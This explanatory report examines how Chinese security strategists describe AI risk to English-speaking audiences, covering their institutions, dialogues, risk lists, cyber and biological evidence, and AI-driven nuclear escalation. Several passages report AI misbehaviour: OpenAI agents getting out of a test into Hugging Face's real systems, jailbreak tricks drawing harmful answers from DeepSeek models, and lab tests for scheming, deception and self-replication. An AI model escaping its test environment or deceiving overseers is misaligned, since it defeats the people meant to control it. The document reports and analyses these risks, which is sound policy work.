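# How Chinese Strategists Describe AI Risk to English-Speaking Audiences

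## Who are the Chinese strategists, and how do they reach English readers?

Since about 2019, a small group of Chinese security specialists has written in English about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Most of them study international relations, and a few are former diplomats or soldiers. They write about terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, military systems that could turn an accident into a crisis, and AI that people can no longer direct or stop. They also write about American technology policy, which they tend to treat as a danger in itself. They usually conclude that China and the United States share the main risks and should manage them together.

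The two governments have moved slowly on the same subject. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they held a first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November that humans must control nuclear weapons. They decided to launch an intergovernmental dialogue in May 2026, when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. Between those dates, experts outside government kept talking. The Chinese participants in the closed meetings often wrote the essays too, and some of their institutions also do research for ministries.

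### The authors

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the most senior of these strategists. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit her with leading work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019. They also name her as head of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank that Tsinghua University in Beijing set up in November 2018. CISS's *About Us* page lists Da Wei, a specialist on American policy, as director, but an October 2026 notice under *Events* lists Fu in that post. Da worked for over two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei* profile. CICIR is a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian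 intelligence service.

Much of the English-language writing comes from three people at CISS. Xiao Qian, a deputy director, writes on AI safety and US-China cooperation. Sun Chenghao, a fellow who runs the centre's US-Europe programme, writes on military AI and nuclear weapons. According to his ChinaFile biography, he has spent time at Yale Law School and at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Dong Ting works on disinformation. Other writers include Qi Haotian, who teaches security studies at Peking University, and Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, both in Shanghai. Qi also travels with CISS delegations, and Lu is a non-resident fellow of the centre.

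Liu Chong works at CICIR, so he is closer to the state than a professor would be. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army, is a non-resident fellow at CISS and often appears in foreign media. Former officers like him can write under their own names on subjects that serving officers seldom discuss in public.

These authors are a separate group from China's AI scientists, though Western readers often confuse the two. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, researches AI systems and directs a Beijing institute that appears to run safety tests on Chinese models. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence international statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng can draw on technical work when he warns about loss of control, whereas Sun relies on the scientists for the technical claim and adds a judgement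 about how governments would react. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes safety discussions and publishes an English newsletter on Chinese AI policy, differs from both groups in that it reports on the debate as well as joining it.

The two circles are linked by the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 and present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues report that Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xiao is a vice dean, co-hosted the launch, and that Fu wrote a newspaper essay about it.

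### Where the essays appear

The most regular outlet is China-US Focus, a commentary website. According to its *About US* page, the site takes submissions only in English, prefers 800 to 1,100 words and publishes no footnotes, and opinions belong solely to the authors. An essay of that length has room for a diagnosis and a few proposals, but little for evidence.

The China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) publishes China-US Focus. CUSEF's *About Us* page says the foundation is privately funded and was founded in Hong Kong in 2008. The Jamestown Foundation's *The China-U.S. Exchange Foundation and United Front Lobbying Laundering in American Politics* counts at least seven American firms with lobbying or public relations contracts from CUSEF since 2010, and ties the foundation to "united front" work, the Communist Party's effort to win over influential people outside its ranks. BLJ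 Worldwide (2024), a public relations firm, named CUSEF as its "foreign principal" in a public filing with the US Justice Department and attached a 2022 contract worth $32,500 a month. The work included promoting the foundation, supporting delegations to China and helping with its website. But American scholars such as David Shambaugh also write for China-US Focus, so a byline there is poor evidence that anyone in Beijing ordered the piece, though it is good evidence that the author wants to reach people in Washington.

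The Central Publicity Department manages *China Daily*, an English-language newspaper directly under the Party's Central Committee, according to State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026). A strategist who publishes there has satisfied the editors of a Party newspaper. Outside the mainland, Fu's essay on the new association ran in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, and Zhou has written for *The Economist*. Editors there want arguments that will interest their own readers, which favours authors who can sound candid.

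CISS has also begun to publish directly. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, it launched an English podcast with Xiao as host and Sun as a guest, and CISS's *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026) advertised the first episode as "a comprehensive Chinese perspective". The same people reach live audiences at conferences. The association debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit, and CISS sent a team to New York for side events during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026.

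### Talks without governments

Diplomats call negotiations between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks between scholars, retired officers, former officials and other experts. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing that August with Chinese agencies, Chinese think tanks and New York's Asia Society.

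The main Track II dialogue on AI pairs CISS with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026. Hass and Kahl (2024) write in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for it and that the teams met in neutral countries. The talks have kept up their pace under both Democratic and Republican administrations. Xu (2025) reported in *China Daily* that Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who leads the American team, counted 11 rounds by January 2025. The fourteenth took place in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with over 40 participants according to CISS (2026). They spent part of that round discussing what the two sides mean by "loss of control" and the misuse of AI by non-state groups. The teams have also produced parallel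 glossaries of AI terms.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant who once worked in government, explained that these dialogues let experts explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Officials can then take up an idea or walk away from it. He also said that officials rarely have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. His colleague Ryan Hass admitted that some rounds seem to produce nothing. The meetings are useful to governments because they commit them to nothing, but for the same reason their statements cannot count as Chinese or American promises.

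CISS runs a parallel series with Europeans through the Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The two organisations discussed possible AI projects in October 2023, then held four dialogues in 2024 and 2025. A fifth followed in Munich in February 2026, the day before the American round opened there. The early meetings sorted risks into categories, and later ones worked through scenarios, such as a military decision-support system that mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) recommends inviting people from defence and foreign ministries as observers, which would move the series towards Track 1.5. A military institution had already taken part by then, as CISS lists the army's National Defense University among the participants in the second round, in May 2024.

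### How close they stand to the state

CISS openly says that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee heads the centre's management committee, and the centre does research commissioned by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Finance. It is funded mainly by donations, according to its *Support Us* page, which invites donors to help Chinese scholars "amplify China's voice" abroad.

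None of this is unusual in China. Singer and colleagues note that academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership and that university presidents are generally Party officials. In *Chinese Thinking on AI Security in Comparative Context* (2019), Triolo and Stix write that China has no true non-governmental organisations in this field, so the government takes part by definition.

Commissioned research gives its authors a good idea of what worries officials and a reason not to embarrass them, but it does not show that a ministry wrote, cleared or even read a given article. When Concordia AI introduced a set of expert views from around the May 2026 summit, it cautioned that they do not reflect official policy but help shape the domestic debate. That seems the right default assumption for any single essay, and readers can refine it by comparing the essay with what the government has said.

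Sometimes a strategist's statements fully match the official position. At UN consultations in Geneva in June 2026, Xiao presented "China's understanding" of key terms in military AI, and CISS (2026) says that she drew on policy documents and official positions. China's disarmament ambassador also briefed the delegation during the trip, and Xiao's role there was close to that of a spokeswoman. Qi, in his essay in Xiao and colleagues' collection, repeats the official line that China seeks no AI arms race, but he also writes that neither country wants just to preserve the status quo, because both hope to use the technology to change things in their own favour. A foreign ministry would be unlikely to volunteer that about its own country, so the remark reads like a scholar's own view.

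Timing is weaker evidence. China-US Focus published essays by Xiao and Sun on 11 May 2026, two days before Trump arrived, and *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called AI safety a shared challenge at about the same time. This could be coordination, or it could equally be the usual commentary that appears everywhere in the week of a summit.

More tellingly, Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset", but no author in the five-essay CISS collection asks Beijing alone to change anything. The American participants are close to their government too, and several have served in it, yet Hass could call the Biden administration's official AI meeting with China "shambolic" on a public podcast. The Chinese authors may agree with their government, but an outsider can't tell agreement from caution, so readers learn little from their praise of Chinese policy and much more from their admissions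 against it.

### Anquan, and the problem of translation

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection against attack, so translators have to choose between them. It became "Security" in CISS's English name and "Safety" in the English name of the association launched in Paris. The association's English name also puts safety before development, reversing the Chinese order.

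Scholars face the same choice when they describe policy. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Xiao credits Beijing with balancing "innovation and safety", while Qi credits it with balancing "development and security". Both are very probably translations of the same stock phrase in Party documents. To an American who works on AI safety, Xiao's version will sound like an ally's and Qi's like a national security official's.

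*Anquan* is also broader than either English word, because official Chinese usage includes "political security", the safety of Communist Party rule. In the same 2019 symposium as Triolo and Stix, the analyst Elsa Kania pointed out that a government think tank's white paper on AI *anquan* counted AI's "hidden dangers" for public opinion among the threats to national security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* assessments, which Singer and colleagues say deal mainly with politically sensitive content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

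The strategists are not necessarily exploiting the ambiguity. When Xiao writes about AI safety for Americans, her examples are cyberattacks and biological misuse, which her readers would also choose. But an author can mislead readers by citing Chinese regulation as proof that Beijing takes "AI safety" seriously, because the regulation may be largely about censorship.

### Framing, and what these texts can show

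Wording can settle an argument early through translation and, more broadly, through framing, which is the choice of what counts as the danger, who causes it and what remedy follows. Take an AI system that is good at finding flaws in the software of power grids. Someone who sees a race between two countries will worry that the rival will get the better system, and will want to deny it chips. Given the same facts, someone who sees a shared hazard will worry about criminals getting any such system, and will want the two governments to share information. Sun openly prefers the second framing, writing in Xiao and colleagues' collection that a focus on risk could "reframe" the two countries from technological competitors into "co-risk bearers".

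People who organise dialogues, at Brookings as much as at CISS, have a professional interest in the view that dialogue is possible. Sun's frame is convenient for them, but its accuracy depends on whether the risks really are shared.

These texts also give a limited view, however closely they are read, because they were written for foreigners by people whom the Chinese system allows to publish and travel abroad. Few are by officers who would operate military AI or by officials who think cooperation with Washington is naive. What scholars and officials write in Chinese for readers at home is separate evidence. The number of English essays can also mislead, because the same text may appear more than once. The pieces by Xiao and Sun that China-US Focus ran in May 2026 open with the same sentences as their chapters in the CISS collection a month later.

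## Which AI dangers do they say China shares with other countries?

Whether China and the United States are "co-risk bearers" depends on the risk, and several of the strategists have published lists of risks. The most recent is in Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which borrows three classes of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a yearly scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first class is misuse by non-state actors. She lists cyberattacks and biological misuse first, then terrorism, organised crime, deepfakes and fraud. The second is malfunctions of the most advanced systems. The third is systemic risk, which covers slower harm to society, and she gives examples from child protection, employment and education.

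Xiao made one change to the categories she borrowed, limiting misuse to non-state actors. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report that Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, gives the category's original name as "malicious use", which could include use by governments. Under Xiao's wording, a state that attacks a rival's power grid with AI falls outside the definition. Her remedies do involve states, because her proposed list of unacceptable cyber activities would mean little unless governments observed it.

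In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) separates the risks of the technology itself from the risks of how people use it. In the first group he lists loss of control, the opacity of large models and "hallucinations" (false statements that models present as fact). In the second he lists threats to biosecurity, help for terrorists and other non-state groups, and deepfakes that erode social trust. He also names unemployment as a subject for dialogue.

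*Shared safety responsibility* (Cai Cuihong, 2026) ran in *China Daily* on the day Xi and Trump met in Beijing. Cai starts from the American columnist Thomas Friedman's argument that the new common threat is the malign use of AI, not another state. AI agents, automated hacking tools and deepfakes could give "small, malign actors" destructive power that only states used to have. Cai also includes autonomous weapons and automated military decisions among the shared dangers, while Sun discusses them separately.

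| Danger | Xiao | Sun | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Terrorists or other small groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfakes or false information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Loss of control | As "malfunction" | Yes | Yes |
| Unemployment | Yes | Yes | Not named |

The lists overlap less than I-agree-with-my-colleague prose might suggest.

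Sun never mentions cyberattacks and Cai never mentions biology, though Xiao puts these two dangers first. A fourth author, the law professor Xiao Junyong, mostly lists consumer protection problems, such as data breaches and algorithmic bias, in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026).

Two of the lists also come from Western sources. That makes sense for authors who want American readers to agree, but it weakens the agreement as evidence. When Xiao and an American expert both cite Bengio's report, they are relying on the same assessment. Xiao gives a reason for the borrowing. In a rare criticism of her own government, she says Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, so the United States has shaped many of the proposed topics.

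Officials have since named similar dangers. Xiao reports that the chair's statement at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminals who abuse AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new official talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

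### What makes a risk shared

The strategists seldom define a shared risk, but three conditions recur in their essays: the danger crosses borders, neither state gains from it, and neither can contain it alone. Xiao states all three in her May 2026 essay, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*. An engineered pathogen easily meets them, since it would spread through both populations whoever released it, and neither government could keep it out by itself.

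If a danger crosses borders but benefits one side, it is a weapon, and rivals have reason to keep it. Countries have reason to share what they learn about a danger that each can fix at home, but they don't much need each other to fix it. Several of the listed dangers seem to be of this second kind. Sun says that all his risks transcend national boundaries, but a Chinese company can reduce its own model's hallucinations without American help, and each government can retrain its own workers.

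Sun's phrase "co-risk bearers" applies to the dangers that meet all three conditions. If one country's laboratories prevent such a disaster, both countries are safer. Sun argues only that this way of thinking could help the two sides find practical areas for cooperation, and he doesn't expect competition to end.

Countries that share a risk may not add to it equally. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Christina Knight and Scott Singer reposted by QOSHE, cites US government research in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Standard tricks for getting round safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. The US government has an interest in that comparison, but *Trump-Xi Summit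 in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a separate evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and their makers cannot recall them. Knight and Singer note that the Chinese government warned in a September 2025 safety framework that open-source models make misuse easier to spread. The strategists say little about this. Cai counts open-source models among China's strengths and does not want security concerns to restrict them. Xiao cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a sign of how close Chinese open-weight models are to the American frontier. She also credits another of these models, from Z.ai, with helping to contain an American AI accident.

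### Cyberattack

Xiao writes that AI lowers the expertise a sophisticated cyberattack requires and speeds up the search for vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an intruder in, so more people can attack more targets. Cai adds that AI makes these attacks much cheaper and that they could disrupt critical infrastructure. Xiao's scenario ends with a government mistaking a criminal's attack for a deliberate move by a rival, which causes a crisis between states.

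Evidence for the early steps is strong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported a largely automated set of attacks using its model in 2025. Some developers now say that their evaluations cannot rule out a "high" level of cyber risk. In a later report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) differs in emphasis from Xiao, finding that attackers gain less from AI's skill at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) than from greater speed and lower costs at every stage of an operation. The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Criminals therefore don't need the most capable AI, and they can use American products as well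 as Chinese ones.

The strongest models could still worsen cyber threats. The Next Web cites an assessment in which Mythos wrote working exploit code on the first attempt more than 83 percent of the time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months.

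The World Internet Conference's report summarises tests in which frontier models carried out multi-step attacks by themselves on practice networks without active defences. It says they could not complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. That finding comes from OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6, so it may not hold for later models, and the same summer OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report also says the number of AI incidents and hazards in the media rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025 and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. These figures cover every kind of AI harm, and the report cautions that more press coverage does not necessarily mean more incidents.

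The Chinese argument is weakest where it claims that neither state gains. That is plausible for criminal attacks on hospitals, but governments also want to break into each other's networks. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials see Mythos as a potential offensive weapon against China. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) describes a speech in which Zhou, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China needed its own offensive and defensive system. Zhou was promoting his company's product, so he had a motive to exaggerate, but his proposal makes sense only if a state can gain from such a tool.

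Protection is also unequal. Anthropic gave a limited version of Mythos to a group of organisations for defensive work, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. These companies can use the model to find their own flaws before an attacker does, but Chinese companies officially can't, because Claude models are officially unavailable in China. Both countries face criminals equipped with AI, but each also has reason to fear the other.

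### Biological misuse

Xiao makes a similar argument about biology. AI already speeds up discovery in medicine and biology, and it could also lower the technical barriers to making something harmful. Small groups or even individuals might acquire abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. The claim that neither state gains is much stronger here, because a contagious pathogen is hard to aim.

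Much of the evidence for alarm comes from developers and expert panels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that several developers say their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Being unable to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. The World Internet Conference's report cites an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists said that progress in tasks such as pathogen design was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

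The best direct test of novices suggests the opposite. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

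Participants had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

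AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be zero or substantial.

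Only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested novices working alone with mid-2025 models, and developers have since released better ones. A trained biologist or an organised group might get much more from AI. Even so, the result counts against the most alarming part of Xiao's claim, that individuals could soon match a state laboratory. Lack of knowledge was only one barrier, since people still had to handle cells, choose reagents and repeat failed steps.

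### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Chinese researchers have tested these dangers too, although Xiao, Sun and Cai do not cite them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, and it developed a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied that framework in July 2025 to 18 models, eight of them Chinese and ten Western. The researchers covered seven areas:

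- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

They then sorted the results into zones. Green means developers can deploy a model routinely and monitor it, yellow means they should strengthen safeguards and control its release, and red means they should suspend development or deployment. The researchers did not assign collusion a zone because they could not judge it from a model's abilities alone.

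No model reached a red zone in July 2025, and none left the green zone for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were yellow for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were yellow for deception or self-replication. In biology and chemistry, the team tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, how much hazardous knowledge they had, and whether they refused dangerous requests. The team could not rule out a yellow rating for most models and said firmer claims would need more detailed study. Knight and Singer write that the laboratory "identified biological and chemical risks in most models", which is stronger than what the laboratory reported.

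A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added 13 newer models and revised five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and collusion. Its main cyber test had 32 environments of increasing realism, from single vulnerable machines to linked networks and targets behind firewalls. On a scale from 0 to 1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. No model completed the longest chain of attacks, because even the best stalled when they had to move from the first machine to the next. The text also says that no model got past the firewalls, but the results table lists three models with one success in three, so it is unclear whether any did.

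These results support Xiao's choice of topics more than the urgency Xiao attaches to them. A Chinese state-backed laboratory tests for the same cyber and biological dangers that Xiao describes to Americans, so these dangers are not raised only with foreigners. But the laboratory found that the models had limited abilities, and its newest cyber results cover models that predate Mythos. Its latest biology results are still those from 2025, although biology is where a Chinese measurement would add most to Xiao's case.

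### How politics shapes the selection

The authors' lists of shared dangers reflect what two rival governments can discuss as well as what the authors fear. Xiao says that systemic risks may be the "least politically sensitive" area and so the easiest one in which the two governments can show goodwill. Sun prefers "less sensitive areas" and advises against rushing into substantive military talks. Cai looks for topics with some room for technical consensus.

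Political convenience cannot fully explain which dangers these writers choose. Children and jobs would be easier subjects, but Xiao starts with misuse, including cyberattacks, a subject on which each government distrusts the other. American authors, who don't have to satisfy a Chinese editor, choose the same dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the United States and China to stop AI models from helping "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But they were also arguing for talks, and terrorists and criminals are a convenient subject for talks because neither government has to defend them.

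Xiao makes biological misuse one of her two starting points and gives fraud only a few words. A ranking by present harm would put fraud above biological misuse. The World Internet Conference's report finds strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, but places biological misuse among the dangers that have not yet produced frequent incidents. Xiao's emphasis is defensible because a pandemic could kill millions of people, but it depends on a judgement about the worst case that she doesn't state. The conference's report leaves out military uses of AI altogether.

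Disinformation is on all three lists, but Dong Ting writes in Xiao and colleagues' collection that it has barely entered the US-China dialogues and usually comes up as an accusation. Mythos, a closed American model, is on none of the lists, though it reportedly worries Chinese officials. It might serve as a state weapon, so it doesn't fit a category reserved for non-state actors.

Many Chinese experts also have other priorities. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes experts and industry figures who still focus on American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Some of them ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks a basic federal framework for regulating AI. Xiao, Sun and Cai speak for the Chinese experts who want to talk to Americans, and they have chosen the dangers that Americans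 are most likely to recognise.

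## How do they think AI could turn a crisis into a war?

Chinese strategists argue that AI could push China and the United States into a war that neither wants by rushing decisions, misinforming leaders or causing an accident that looks like an attack. They treat military AI as a shared danger even though the two countries' armed forces are developing it with each other in mind. This rivalry makes it a more awkward subject than terrorist misuse of AI, which a government can condemn without giving anything up.

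They are writing as older safeguards are lapsing. Perry World House, at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It also suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear questions.

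### Qi Haotian's three levels

Qi (2026) gives the fullest account in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*. He starts with single weapons and moves up to nuclear strategy, describing different routes to escalation along the way.

At the tactical level, AI processes intelligence faster, lets unmanned systems act more independently and shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. These are advantages in a fight, but they also give people fewer chances to notice a mistake. Qi thinks the danger is fairly limited because the uses are still narrow, though he says trouble could spill over. He doesn't describe how, but one plausible route is that a drone misidentifies a target and kills the other side's sailors, and the two governments then have to deal with the deaths.

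At the operational level, a commander responsible for a whole theatre uses AI to combine reports from many sources and suggest actions. The main problem here is that nobody can check the advice. Even a commander with plenty of time can be wrong if the algorithm is opaque or its data are poor. Qi adds that a very fast battlefield could move too quickly for commanders or "seduce" them, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. The scenario from the CISS talks with Europeans, in which a decision-support system mistakes a civilian ship for a threat, belongs at this level.

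At the strategic level, the person receiving the advice may be a president. Qi fears that biased algorithms, flawed data, deepfakes or cyberattacks could mislead leaders when tension is already high. He also argues that AI sits at many points in the network of people and computers that leaders rely on to know what is happening, so the usual image of a machine "controlling the button" is too simple.

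Qi gives no incidents or figures to show how likely any of this is. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American participant in the dialogue with CISS, concedes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. Speed could also help in some cases. A commander who gets a clear picture ten minutes sooner has ten more minutes to think, unless the other side has sped up too and may fire first. Qi's argument therefore depends on both armies automating at the same time.

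He expects them to, because each side fears falling behind and answers the other's deployments with its own, so both could "win the race but lose security". Chinese-language writing supports him on this point. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, many by military officers and defence engineers. The articles overwhelmingly urged China to move faster, and only a few urged caution.

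Qi and Xiao Qian disagree about what drives this race. In her reply to Sisson, Xiao says the race has many features of a security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's term for a situation in which states make each other less safe while trying to protect themselves. Qi thinks the situation is worse, because both countries also want to change things in their own favour. If Xiao is right, each government could calm the other by showing that its aims are defensive, but that reassurance would be partly untrue if Qi is right.

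### How better detection threatens nuclear stability

Qi's most serious argument concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. It runs as follows:

1. A country deters a nuclear attack by making sure that enough of its weapons would survive one.
2. AI improves reconnaissance and targeting, so the stronger country has a better chance of finding and destroying those weapons.
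3. The stronger country may start to think that it could disarm its rival. Qi calls this "both a possibility and a temptation".
4. The weaker country, no longer sure that its weapons would survive, faces a "use it or lose it" choice in a crisis.

Qi concludes that either pressure would weaken deterrence. The pressures also reinforce each other, because the stronger country has more reason to strike if it expects the weaker one to fire early, and the weaker one has more reason to fire early if it expects a strike.

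Qi doesn't say which country is weaker, but judging by warhead numbers, it is China. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads. The American stockpile is about 3,700, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. A small arsenal depends far more on staying hidden. As a hypothetical example, if a surprise attack destroyed 90 percent of either arsenal, China would have 60 warheads left and the United States 370. If better detection raised the share to 99 percent, China would have 6 and the United States 37.

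Chinese military researchers openly name the United States. A *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found a fear that American AI could help locate China's nuclear missiles, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China expects AI to help American forces quickly hit Chinese weapons as they leave their hiding places or start to move, according to World Journal's *紐時：美AI強權恐衝擊中核武戰略 解放軍核彈頭危險了*.

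La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) cautions that the review reports fears and forecasts. The review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or concealed ones. China is also making its missiles harder to find by spreading its forces out. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine.

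AI could turn a crisis into a war even if the technology doesn't work, because the danger depends on what leaders believe. A Chinese leader who wrongly thinks China's missiles are exposed has the same reason to fire early as one who is right, and an American leader who makes the same mistake might be tempted to attack. Engineers can correct such mistakes only if someone trusts them enough to listen, and neither military has much reason to tell the other how well its sensors work.

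### The missing sentence about no first use

"Use it or lose it" is an odd worry for a country that promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Of the two versions of Qi's essay, only the one in Xiao and colleagues' collection addresses this. It says that the principle of "no first use" and initiatives for "mutual no-first-use" are needed to make the balance more stable. The China-US Focus version, dated 12 June 2026, has the same paragraph without that sentence.

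Qi or an editor could have added the sentence to one version or cut it from the other, perhaps only because of length. Either way, readers of the American-facing version get Qi's diagnosis but not the remedy Beijing prefers. The sentence matches official policy, and China has pressed the idea for three decades. According to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, Beijing sent a draft treaty on mutual no first use to the other four recognised nuclear powers in January 1994 and raised the proposal again in July 2024.

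A no-first-use pledge would only partly address the problem Qi describes, that one country may become able to destroy the other's weapons. It wouldn't remove that ability, and inspectors can't verify a promise about a future decision. The pledge would also allow attacks on nuclear forces with conventional missiles or cyber weapons, which AI may improve just as much.

China's own pledge not to use nuclear weapons first also leaves room for a launch on a false warning. The Pentagon says China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy warheads landed. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that the Chinese white paper mentions better early warning and rapid response but does not confirm this. A leader could regard such a launch as retaliation that keeps the pledge,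 even though it would be a first strike if the warning was false.

### AI inside nuclear command systems

Such a warning would travel through a country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, known as NC3. Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in these systems "unrealistic". In Xiao and colleagues' collection, he says that both countries should also consider the possible benefits of combining AI with nuclear systems. He doesn't list them, but a program that recognised a faulty sensor, for example, could prevent a false alarm. Rather than ban AI completely, he would examine nuclear systems step by step, from deployment to the final decision, and look for red lines that both governments could accept.

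In his reply to Sisson, Sun is clearer about where those lines might run. He writes that nuclear command should keep a person either approving each action or supervising and able to step in. Some intelligence and logistics systems could gradually operate without constant human control, because they don't directly trigger lethal force.

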